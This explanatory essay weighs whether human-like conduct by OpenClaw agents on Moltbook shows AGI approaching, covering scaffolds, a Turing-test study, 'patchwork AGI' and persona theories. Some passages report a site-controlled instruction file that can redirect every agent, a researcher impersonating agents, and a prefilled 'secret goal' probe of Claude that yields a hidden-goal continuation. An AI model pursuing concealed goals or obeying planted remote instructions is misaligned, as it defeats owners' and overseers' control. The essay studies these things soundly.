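# Whether human-like behaviour by AI agents is evidence of approaching artificial general intelligence

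## What are AI agents, and what was claimed when they began talking to one another?

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that software runs in a loop, so that the model can use tools, keep notes and take many steps towards a goal. In early 2026, large numbers of agents began exchanging messages in public, and many of the messages read as though people had written them. Agents complained about their owners, argued over philosophy and wrote the tenets of a mock religion. Some observers took this as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches capable people across most intellectual tasks, was close. Others replied that the agents were reproducing the forum threads and science fiction in their training text, or that people were behind the posts. This dispute does not depend on whether agents experience anything.

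### How a text predictor becomes an agent

An LLM starts as a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training on enough text, including a great deal of forum conversation and fiction, the network can continue almost any passage in the same manner.

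Developers then train the network further. Some of this training teaches the model to follow instructions and to present a steady character, called its persona. Developers also train the model with reward. The model attempts a task whose result a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and training makes the kinds of output that led to success more likely. This output includes the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Writing a convincing forum post may require little beyond text prediction, but the ability to repair a broken program over forty steps probably depends a good deal on training with reward.

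The model itself only turns text into text. The software around it, called the scaffold, makes it an agent. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, the scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of such systems, uses "agent" for anything powered by a language model that can plan and act towards goals over repeated rounds.

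The best-known scaffold of early 2026 was OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the owner's computer and connects a model of the owner's choice to messaging apps, files and the web. The owner configures the agent through separate plain text files for its persona, operating instructions, a user profile, notes on tools and long-term memory. OpenClaw puts the persona, instructions and user profile into the model's prompt at every turn, and by default the agent can edit all of these files. The standard persona file includes the directions "have opinions" and "be genuinely helpful", according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). An agent that gives opinions on a forum may therefore be following its default persona file.

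### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a forum for agents, and Meta bought it in March. The site copies Reddit in that agents post in topic-based communities ("submolts"), comment and vote. People may read but are not supposed to take part. To sign up an agent, its owner sends it a link to an instruction file, the agent registers itself, and the owner confirms on X that the agent is theirs. The posts that drew attention were about overthrowing humans, about consciousness, and about Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion with five tenets and a scripture, "The Book of Molt".

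Moltbook's size is hard to state. The British software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, recorded 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts on the site's own counter two days after the launch. A week later the counter showed more than 1.6 million agents. But Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that the security firm Wiz had found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, and that a Wiz researcher had got his own agent to register a million accounts. The researcher also found that anyone with some technical skill could pose as any agent. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, give a sounder figure. They collected 1.3 million posts up to 9 March and counted 120,811 accounts that had written at least one.

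### One visit to the forum

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. The control agent, for example, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with OpenClaw's default files, except for a checklist that the researchers wrote and gave to all thirteen.

A timer starts each visit. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the scheduled check-in, or "heartbeat", comes every 30 minutes by default; the control agent made about 400 visits in the week, or one every 25 minutes. Each time, the scaffold sent the model one line, which refers to the agent's persona file: "Check your Moltbook heartbeat and engage per your SOUL.md personality." OpenClaw's ordinary check-ins also put the wake-up line where a user's request would go, so an agent that seems to visit the forum unprompted has just received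 a prompt.

Next the model writes a command to fetch the forum's feed. The scaffold sends it to Moltbook's server, which returns recent posts as text. Outside experiments, agents get this part of their checklist from Moltbook itself. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe how an agent downloads a file of instructions from the site at each visit and follows it step by step. Whoever controls that file can change what every agent on the site does. On 5 February the site's operators used it to increase check-ins from every four hours to every half hour.

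The decision whether to post is also an item on the list. Glama's *Moltbook*, a third-party summary of an early version of the checklist, gives it as the sixth of eight steps, in which the agent considers posting and checks whether 24 hours have passed since its last post. Other steps cover reading private messages, voting, commenting and, only when needed, notifying the owner. With all this and the other agents' posts in its prompt, the model produces the continuation that its training makes likely, which may be a comment, a new post or nothing. If it writes a post, the scaffold submits it with the agent's key. If it finds nothing to do, in OpenClaw's default routine it replies with a fixed acknowledgement that the software discards.

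The visit ends when the model stops producing text, and the agent does nothing more until the timer or an incoming message starts it again. Only text carries over, in the form of the memory files and a transcript of the session, which OpenClaw summarizes when it grows too long. After a week, the control agent had been active in eight communities, and its posts and comments averaged 92 words.

The design does not always work this way in practice. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites Eziz's finding that the original four-hour rhythm did not reliably appear in the times of posts. Shapira and colleagues, who kept six OpenClaw agents running for two weeks in February, found that scheduled tasks often failed to run and that people started most of what the agents did. The agents could have written themselves to-do lists and worked through them over successive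 check-ins, but they almost never did, even after a software update fixed part of the scheduling problem. Instead, they asked for detailed instructions. The study covered only six agents on two models, and the models and scaffold have changed since, but these were the same kind of agent that people were reading about on Moltbook in the same weeks.

### What people said about it

Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, made the boldest claim. Huamani quotes him as saying that the launch ushered in the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI could surpass human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called what was happening "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". Takeoff is a hypothetical period of very rapid AI improvement, and "adjacent" stops short of saying it had begun. Platformer's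 *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* quotes this remark and reports that the screenshots he was quoting turned out to be fake. Within about a week, Karpathy had backtracked and called the site a "dumpster fire".

Willison held two views that people often treat as rivals, though they fit together well enough. "Most of it is complete slop," he told Cade Metz of the New York Times; one bot wonders whether it is conscious, and the others "just play out science fiction scenarios they have seen in their training data". In the same article, Metz reports in paraphrase that Willison saw the bots as evidence that agents had become significantly more powerful over the past few months. Willison reproduced this paraphrase on his blog without objection. An agent's ability to install software, hold an account and operate a phone is a different kind of evidence from what it writes about its inner life.

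Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies AI, was not surprised by the content. He told Huamani that models are trained on Reddit and science fiction about AI, so an agent sent to post on Moltbook will produce something that "looks very much like a Reddit comment with AI tropes". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought the underlying software would outlast the forum. In a remark quoted by Wilson and colleagues, he said Moltbook was maybe a passing fad, "but OpenClaw is not". Altman was not a neutral judge, since Steinberger announced within two weeks that he was joining OpenAI.

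### What would count as AGI

None of these remarks comes with a definition of AGI, and without one it is impossible to tell whether Moltbook bears on the matter. Three working definitions cover most of what people mean:

- On a breadth definition, an AGI matches capable people across most intellectual tasks.
- On a professional definition, it does better than a highly skilled practitioner in every occupation whose work is not mainly physical. This is demanding, since one such occupation out of reach is enough to fail.
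- On a learning definition, it takes up an unfamiliar kind of task about as readily as a capable person, without having trained on tasks like it.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, told Huamani that the industry's explicit goal is agents "that could do anything that a human could do, but better". If he is right, the professional definition is the closest to what AI companies are aiming for.

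Even if agents wrote the Book of Molt with no help, it would be only slight evidence of breadth. Composing a parody of scripture in a consistent voice is an intellectual task of a sort, but chatbots could write pastiche well before Moltbook. On the professional definition, the text is almost no evidence of general intelligence, because it doesn't show whether the same system could keep a company's accounts or run a lawsuit. It is no stronger as evidence on the learning definition, since religious parody and forum threads are very familiar material.

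Shapira and colleagues observed a much less dramatic episode that is stronger evidence. One of their agents set up a complete email service over several hours, comparing providers, finding the right command-line tools, and correcting its own wrong assumptions. Office work consists largely of such chains of tasks, so the episode bears directly on the professional definition. It would also bear on the learning definition if the tools had been new to the model, but nobody established that they were. The researchers had to step in by hand for much of the other setup work, so the episode shows only what such an agent could sometimes do.

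### Candidate causes

Five explanations are on the table for any striking thing that an agent does.

The first is human direction. A person may have written the post, asked for it, or configured the agent in a way that made it likely. Stewart guessed that Moltbook held a mixture of human text, AI text, and AI text on a theme a person had chosen. Even a few lines in the persona file, the mildest form of direction, have large effects. Wilson and colleagues gave four agents the same model and changed only that file. Posts and comments averaged 9 words for the agent told to speak rarely and 261 for the one given the role of explainer. Readers of the forum cannot check for such direction because the configuration files are on the owner's private machine, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out.

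Unlike instructions from owners, the platform's instructions also reach agents whose owners had nothing particular in mind. ClawHub's *Moltbook*, a copy of the site's instructions in a public registry of OpenClaw add-ons, includes "Start discussions about AI topics" in a list of ideas to try. Its sample search queries include one about what agents think of consciousness and one about how they handle memory, alongside others on debugging and tool calling. The agents often discussed their own nature, but the site's instructions had put the subject in front of them. The instructions also had a large effect on how much agents posted. Around 1 March the operators rewrote the checklist and told agents not to post merely because some time had passed, and Zerhoudi and colleagues measured a 48% fall in posts per day. They had only four days of data after the change and no comparison group, so the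 exact figure is uncertain.

Mollick and Willison explain the behaviour as imitation, in which the model reproduces conduct that its training text makes likely for such a character in such a setting. A scene that resembles the start of a familiar story is enough to make the model act dramatically, even without instructions to do so. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary persisted through all six changes they tracked in the site's instructions, and they attribute these habits to the models. This finding is consistent with imitation, but equally consistent with developers having trained a persona into the models after the initial training on text.

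Another explanation is skill trained on tasks. Reward training teaches agents to do things that text prediction alone would do badly, such as issuing correct commands, noticing an error message and trying again, but the resulting skills may be quite narrow. General ability is a stronger hypothesis, in which the behaviour comes from skills that would also work on tasks unlike anything in training. Of the five explanations, this is the one that would mean AGI is closer on all three definitions. An observer can't tell from a single success which of these two hypotheses is correct.

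Several of these causes can act at once. In one of the posts that Willison admired, an agent announced that its human had given it "hands". It could now control his Android phone from a distant server, and had opened TikTok and scrolled through the videos. The Times reported what was very likely the same feat, but said the bot had built a way to control a phone after its creator asked for one. In the post, the owner plays a bigger part, since he installed the add-on for phone control and connected the device. The site supplied a community for things learned today and a routine for posting there. The post's headline follows a Reddit formula, and operating the phone took real skill with tools.

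The event described in such a post may also be real. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026), an essay written after the site's first weekend, proposes asking whether each post has real causes and effects, and leaving the agents' inner lives to philosophers. The same blog's *Best Of Moltbook* traced one early story, which other agents had doubted, to a Reddit comment in which the agent's owner had described the same thing. Stories confirmed in this way were not purely invented, but it remains unclear how much of the telling came from the owner, the site or the model. It is also unclear whether the agent with the phone could have controlled a device for which nobody had written an add-on.

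## Why might agents' dealings with one another be a sign of approaching AGI?

When an agent scrolls through TikTok on its owner's phone and then tells a forum about it, some readers will notice how human the post sounds. Others will think of the skill it takes to operate a phone from a distant server, or of the thousands of other agents that can now read the post and copy the method. Each observation leads to a different argument that AGI is approaching, and each argument has its own weak points.

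### The argument from resemblance

The simplest argument infers a human-like cause from human-like conduct:

1. When people debate, joke, organise and hand out work, their general intelligence produces the conduct.
2. AI agents now show similar conduct.
3. Similar conduct probably has a similar cause.

Conclusion: general intelligence, or something close to it, probably produces the agents' conduct.

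The reasoning goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed an "imitation game" in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the person. If the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Turing argued that nobody would then have grounds to call only the person intelligent. He wanted the game to cover almost any field of human endeavour, so that a machine could not pass with a few rehearsed tricks.

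In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this game with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Interrogators chatted with a person and an AI system at once for five minutes on a split screen, then said which was the person. The researchers tested two LLMs, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with and without instructions to play a certain persona. For comparison, they also tested an older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table gives the share of the 1,023 games in which interrogators took the AI system for the person, which would be 50% if they had guessed at random.

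| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human far more often than they picked the real people it competed with. The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who leaves out full stops, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much. These instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score, but telling a model how to write does not make it more intelligent. Jones and Bergen call the role of the prompt "a distinction without a difference", since developers could train the same persona into the model. That is a fair answer to doubts about whether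 the system passed, but it does not establish what the test measures.

Jones and Bergen's own data weaken the argument from resemblance. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a real person. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures human-likeness and does not directly test intelligence. They add, reasonably, that tricks of style cannot fully explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than an actual person in the next window. Moltbook's readers have no such person to compare an agent with, and most of them never ask it questions, so a convincing forum post is weaker evidence of resemblance than a win in this experiment.

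Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a much bolder version of the argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February. They claim that current LLMs already have general intelligence. (The linguist Leon Bergen, one of the four, is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the experiment.) Their central argument is that machines should be judged by the same standard as people, who infer intelligence in one another "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, without looking inside anyone's head.

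Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in a piece for the University of California. The lowest is conversation at the level of a Turing test. The expert tier requires gold medals in olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the best LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that few people reach the last. They also reject as unfair the demands that a system never be wrong, that it master every field, or that it work the way a brain does.

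They concede that current LLMs do not form their own goals, and that even agents mostly act when a user sets them a task. They compare such a system to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Their case therefore rests on the problems these systems have solved, and agents' apparent sociability on Moltbook adds nothing to it.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. Daniel Story makes a related complaint at Daily Nous, that the comment starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but dismisses the demand for a body as bias when critics point to tasks that involve movement. Someone can accept that LLMs have a kind of general intelligence and still deny that they match capable people across most intellectual tasks.

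The deeper dispute is over premise 3. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also at Daily Nous, makes two objections to it, of which the second is less famous but better. The first is an old thought experiment in which a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, would pass any typed test without being intelligent. This proves that behaviour cannot guarantee intelligence, but premise 3 is only a claim about what is probable, and nobody could build the table.

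Maudlin's other example is a shopper who judges at a glance whether a piece of fruit grew on a plant. In an ordinary grocery, she can rely on that judgment. If she learns that many people have been making objects that look like fruit, she should trust it much less, though her eyes are as good as before. Likewise, one would expect a network trained on human writing to produce human-sounding text whether or not it has general ability.

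Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature. He argues that the known mechanism of an LLM, statistical token prediction, is enough to explain its behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. To establish AGI, he would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. This standard is too strict, because every program does only what its mechanism makes it do, so no software could meet it, however capable. The term "token prediction" also describes the task on which developers train the network, and explains little about how the network performs it. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers "lack a detailed account" of how the models' abilities emerged.

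Some experimental evidence also supports doubting premise 3. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims for LLMs, replied to the comment with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The reply describes a comparison in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models stayed confident. The matching verdicts had hidden a difference in how people and models reached them, which matters in practice because an overconfident judge will fail in other cases.

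Premise 3 works well between two people, who share a biology and much of their upbringing, but badly between a person and a system trained on people's writing. It works worse for behaviour that can be produced in many ways, such as a plausible complaint about one's boss, than for behaviour that can be produced in far fewer, such as a correct solution to a new olympiad problem.

### The argument from prerequisites

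This suggests a more careful question, which is what an agent must be able to do for a given behaviour to occur at all. The argument then runs:

1. To read a forum, use tools and keep a project going, an agent needs certain skills, such as following a long exchange, issuing correct commands and recovering from errors.
2. Earlier systems lacked these skills, and current agents have them.
3. An AGI would need the same skills.

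Conclusion: agents' activities show that developers have cleared some of the obstacles to AGI.

The conclusion is modest, and premises 2 and 3 are fairly well supported. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of companies' agents, traces the technical steps that let LLMs act. The ReAct method had models alternate between written reasoning and actions, and Toolformer showed that a language model could teach itself to call external tools. An LLM without such abilities could describe how to install a program but could not install it.

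Premise 1 is the weak one, because it is easy to credit the model with work that something else does. The same framework uses a list of properties that make a system an agent. It must have a goal, receive information about its environment and act on that environment. A fuller kind of agent also repeats this cycle and adapts to feedback. On Moltbook, people and software supply the goal, the incoming posts and the repetition, and the model has to choose the commands and the words. Whether it also has to adapt varies a great deal with the behaviour:

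| Behaviour | What people and software supply | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Posting about being an AI | Timer, persona file, suggested topics | Write fluently in a familiar genre |
| Replying to another agent | The other agent's post, as text in the prompt | Stay roughly on the subject |
| Telling other agents to wait or go ahead | A channel for messages | Issue an order; track what the others are doing, if the order is to be of use |
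| Setting up an email service over several hours | Command line, web access | Choose tools, notice its own mistakes, try another way |
| Continuing a project for weeks without requests | Timer and memory files | Decide what comes next and leave notes that make sense later |

ELIZA shows how little the first two rows require. It has no knowledge, yet interrogators picked it as the human over a real person in nearly a quarter of games. Many picked it because it seemed too rude to be an AI.

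In 2026, fourteen AI agents held a half-hour dinner party in a chatroom while their owners ate at a restaurant in New York, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. The organiser's agent asked everyone to state one request for help and one offer. Some agents offered to compare notes, others misunderstood and asked a question, and one invited the other agents to be guests on its podcast if their owners wished. "They didn't achieve anything, but it was fascinating to watch them try," one owner said. The agents needed only to read a prompt and answer it, and some did so incorrectly. Anyone who sees business networking in the transcript will also credit them with judging people and finding opportunities, which the task did not require.

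The lower rows of the table are different. The agent that set up an email service in Shapira and colleagues' study had to notice errors and change course. This matters because, as a commenter explains in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion among philosophers, someone with a skill, as opposed to a mere habit, does one thing in order to bring about another. An agent that drops an email provider because it lacks a feature the job needs at least behaves this way, unlike an agent that posts because posting is next on its checklist. The last row would be the strongest evidence, but Shapira and colleagues' study found that agents almost never set themselves tasks and worked through them.

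Even when a behaviour requires skill, it may not be the kind of skill that matters most for AGI. *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, suggests that scaling up existing agents might be enough to reach AGI. It also defines AGI by the ability to generalise to unfamiliar situations, and notes that this is why tests of AGI use novel tasks with few examples. The suggestion about scaling needs an argument that it would produce this ability, since skills that come from training on particular tasks may be narrow. Skilled tool use is therefore good evidence of progress towards AGI under the professional definition, but much weaker evidence under the learning definition.

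### The argument from collective ability

Both arguments so far look for general ability inside a single agent. A third looks for it in the network:

1. A group of limited members can do things that none of them can do alone.
2. AI agents can form such groups by dividing work, passing each piece to a suitable agent, checking the results and keeping shared records.
3. A network that could in this way do nearly everything capable people do would be an AGI, whatever its members were like.

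AGI may arrive through agents' dealings with one another while each agent is still limited, and effective cooperation between agents would be a sign that AGI is approaching.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most developed version of this idea, which they call "patchwork AGI", in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They compare it to a firm or research institute, which can take on problems that no single expert could. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas reach a similar view from the history of intelligence in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in Science in 2026. They argue that each earlier leap came from a new way of combining minds, such as language, writing or bureaucracy, and did not require individual brains to improve. Sumerian grain accounts, for example, worked even though the scribes who kept them did not understand their role in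 the economy.

The mechanism starts with division of labour. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, someone wants a financial report on a company. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the job. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to find trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. The agents may differ in their tools, scaffolds or model training. Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to favour such specialists, because a company has little reason to pay for the most powerful model when a cheaper one will do.

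Routing means sending each task to the agent best able to do it. In a small team, the orchestrator can use a fixed list of what each agent does, but agents in a large network need a way to discover what others can do and common formats for requests and replies. Two such standards already exist: the Model Context Protocol, for connecting models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, for messages between agents. Tomašev and colleagues think standards of this kind may matter as much as better individual agents. They also point out that a better orchestrator could suddenly raise the ability of the entire network without any improvement in its members.

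Their example has no step for checking, but the mechanism depends on it. Suppose a job has twenty steps and agents get each step right nine times in ten. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the job, it succeeds only 12% of the time. Now add a checker that catches eight errors in ten and never rejects good work, and let an agent redo a rejected step once. Each step then comes out right about 97% of the time, and the job succeeds 57% of the time. If the checker catches only two errors in ten, the job succeeds 18% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a network of unreliable agents could become reliable, and how poor checking could prevent it. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, since copies should find it easier to work toward the same goal, but copies are also likely to overlook the same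 mistakes when they check one another's work.

Shared memory, such as a database that all agents can search and add to, lets agents build on what others have found. But Tomašev and colleagues describe agents filling such a database with redundant summaries, which makes it harder for every other agent to find what it needs. They propose charging a fee for repetitive entries. Without some such measure, a larger network could have less usable knowledge than a smaller one.

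Evans and colleagues add a way for the structure to grow as needed. An agent facing a hard problem can start copies of itself, give them different parts and combine their answers, and any copy can do the same. They cite their own work on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, as evidence that argument among perspectives improves reasoning. The models' chains of thought contained something like a debate, with objections and corrections, and strengthening this pattern improved accuracy on hard tasks. Training that rewarded only correct answers made such debates more common.

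This result doesn't carry over easily to agents on a forum. Training kept the kinds of debate that led the reasoning models to right answers, whereas agents on a forum collect votes and comments, and nothing ensures that the useful arguments win. Evans and colleagues nonetheless call OpenClaw and Moltbook "embryonic glimpses" of a future of billions of interacting minds. Tomašev and colleagues are more careful and say that their framework concerns a future network, not today's agents.

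Premise 2 is therefore the one to test. Agents can send each other tasks, and The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic often split large assignments among several agents. The test is whether the group gains an ability its members lack. The financial report is a poor example of this, because a single agent with a search tool, a document reader and a code interpreter could attempt all of it. The four agents may only be pooling their access to tools. Sharing out the same work to finish it faster is useful, but it does not bring the network any closer to doing everything people can do.

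Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They would also track the hardest tasks that the best teams of agents complete, how often new combinations of agents yield new abilities, and whether stable, closely connected groups form within the network. A fair test of the first sign would compare a team of ten agents with the best single agent using the same tools and total computing budget, since ten agents will often beat one merely by making ten attempts.

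Whether a network of agents counts as AGI also depends on what people do in it. In one passage, Tomašev and colleagues imagine a mature economy of agents in which people mainly handle orchestration and verification. If people do this routing and checking, which are two of the hardest parts of the mechanism, the network is a very productive tool that people operate. Later in the paper they set a stricter condition, under which agents may hire people for narrow or physical jobs but must set the objectives and coordinate the work themselves. Only a network that meets this condition would be a patchwork AGI in any interesting sense.

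It is also unclear whether groups of agents would reach AGI before a single agent does. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues supported the claim that single agents were too limited by citing time horizons of under three hours for most models on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for one model at a 50% success rate. Groups improve when their individual agents do, but there is also less for a group to add when each agent can do more alone.

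### If every agent is only an imitator

If the sceptics are right and each agent merely reproduces what a person in its role would be likely to write, the argument from resemblance fails. It is an inference from human-like conduct to a human-like cause, and here the cause would be imitation. More posts, or more convincing ones, would not help, because imitation would explain those too.

The argument from collective ability is largely unaffected, because it doesn't depend on why an agent's work is good. If Agent C produces the figures that a competent clerk would produce, the figures are right, and Agent D can use them. Evans and colleagues make the same point about courtrooms, which work because "judge" and "attorney" are well-defined roles that different people can fill. If a network of imitators kept accounts, ran drug trials and managed construction projects as well as people do, it would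 meet the breadth definition of AGI. Maudlin could still deny that the network was intelligent, but that might not matter to an employer deciding whether to hire people.

Imitation would still limit the network. Its members would be reliable on jobs that resemble those in their training, so an unfamiliar job would first have to be broken into familiar pieces. For a new kind of problem, finding the right pieces is often most of the work, and the orchestrator would need to handle novelty, which imitators, on this supposition, cannot do. A network of imitators could therefore go a long way towards meeting the breadth definition while remaining far from meeting the learning definition.

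## Can imitation explain human-like conduct, and does that rule out ability?

Sceptics who call agents imitators may mean that an agent's training text explains why it behaves like a person, or they may be making the stronger claim that the agent therefore has no real ability. Good evidence supports the first claim, at least for the subjects agents raise and the characters they present. The second claim does not follow from the first, and it is probably false for current models.

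### How a text predictor comes to play a part

To predict text well, a network has to pick up clues about who is speaking and where. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. In one model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. A network can only make that continuation likely if it has learned something about rivalry and motive. Similarly, the next comment in a forum thread depends on the poster's aims, personality and style.

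An ideal predictor would in effect take a weighted average over the kinds of speaker who might be writing:

P(text | prompt) = Σₖ P(speaker k | prompt) × P(text | speaker k, prompt)

A weighted sum over possible writers is a useful way to see what a prompt does, though nobody has shown that a network computes one. Suppose an agent is about to comment on a Reddit-like site. In this invented example, the forum thread alone makes the writer of the next comment 95% likely to be a human and 5% likely to be an AI character. If 1% of the human's comments would be about the writer's own consciousness, against 40% of the AI character's, the chance that the next comment is on that subject is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 3%. If we then add a line telling the model that it is an AI agent, and this raises the AI character's share to 90%, the chance becomes 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.40, or about 36%.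 The chance rises even though nobody has asked for a post about consciousness and the model is no more capable than before.

For an agent in that position, the training text makes several things likely:

- Forum habits picked up from Reddit, such as complaints about one's boss and analyses of what the top posts have in common.
- Details of a human life, because nearly everyone who writes "I" on the internet is human. One Moltbook agent claimed that it "used to spend weeks" debating software architecture, although agents of its kind had existed for only a few weeks.
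- The AI characters of science fiction, especially the machine that turns on people to protect itself, as in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films.
- Talk of consciousness and memory, which comes both from fiction and from technical writing about how language models work. An agent's lament that it forgets everything between sessions can therefore be both a familiar theme and roughly true.

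Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought the one real novelty in Moltbook was that the agents were "playing themselves". An agent playing an AI assistant with a certain owner and certain tasks really did have that owner and those tasks. He sent his own agent to the site, and its comments resembled the other agents' comments. When asked about one of its comments, it replied that it had connected a discussion of lost memory to the files it was debugging for him at the time.

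Developers' later training favours one character, the helpful assistant, in almost every setting, but the prompt still determines the genre. In his essay on Moltbook's first weekend, Alexander described a spin-off site that parodied 4chan, a message board notorious for abuse. The agents there correctly used the board's special format for telling stories, but they weren't especially offensive. One would expect this if the setting determines the form of a post and later training keeps the character the same. However, Alexander suspected that people were involved in all of these projects, so the evidence is only anecdotal.

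### What stands behind the part

Writers who accept this mechanism disagree about what plays the part. The pseudonymous writer janus (2022), in *Simulators*, separates the network from the characters it generates. The network is a simulator, like the laws of physics, and the characters are simulacra, like the things that happen under those laws. The laws of physics are not directed at any particular animal's survival. In janus's view, a text predictor is likewise not directed at its characters' goals, and will generate a villain's clever plan and then the villain's downfall if such stories usually go that way. It can simulate characters with any goals and any degree of skill up to the limit of its own power.

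janus also thinks that the word "mimicry" undersells prediction. Most prompts that produce sensible text never appeared in the training data, so the network must recombine what it has learned. The results can also be better than the examples. The Decision Transformer, a model for games and control tasks, learned from random sequences of moves and could still produce efficient ones when its prompt called for a good outcome.

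In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe chatbots in everyday terms without crediting them with human minds. They compare a chatbot to an improvising actor, who has no script and works out the character along the way. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person normally settles on an object before answering. If a player gives up, asks a chatbot to reveal its object and then regenerates the answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies, because it had never settled on one. They add that the chatbot could avoid this by recording the object in a hidden note. An agent's memory files do something similar for its character, so agents may play more consistent characters than the chatbots of 2023 did.

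Both of these accounts describe models that have only learned to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well theirs applies after reinforcement learning, or training with reward. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe models that have had this later training. In their account, a model first learns to simulate a huge range of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Claude's users mostly interact with this character.

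Some evidence for imitation comes from odd outputs. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's hidden reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". Claude's training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but writing about AI takeover often uses the example of an AI that fills the world with them. Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. One group of researchers found a pattern that tracks how far a model is behaving as an AI assistant. The pattern existed before the model was trained as an assistant, when it tracked helpful, professional human characters.

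Marks and colleagues don't claim to know how much of the behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. A middle possibility is that a simple mechanism switches between characters, perhaps to keep users engaged, although no single character has that aim.

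One of their experiments counts against the idea that a trained model is still purely a predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a plan for mass poisoning. The model completed the user's sentence with the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, the version without later training mostly treated the two results as about equally likely, so later training had changed the model's predictions even about a coin toss in a user's message.

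The account is hard to refute. Marks and colleagues count human-like behaviour as evidence for it, but when a model claims that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, they suggest that the network was simulating the Assistant and lacked the ability to do it properly. That may well be right, but the theory needs other tests because it can explain both human and inhuman behaviour.

### Changing how the training text depicts AI

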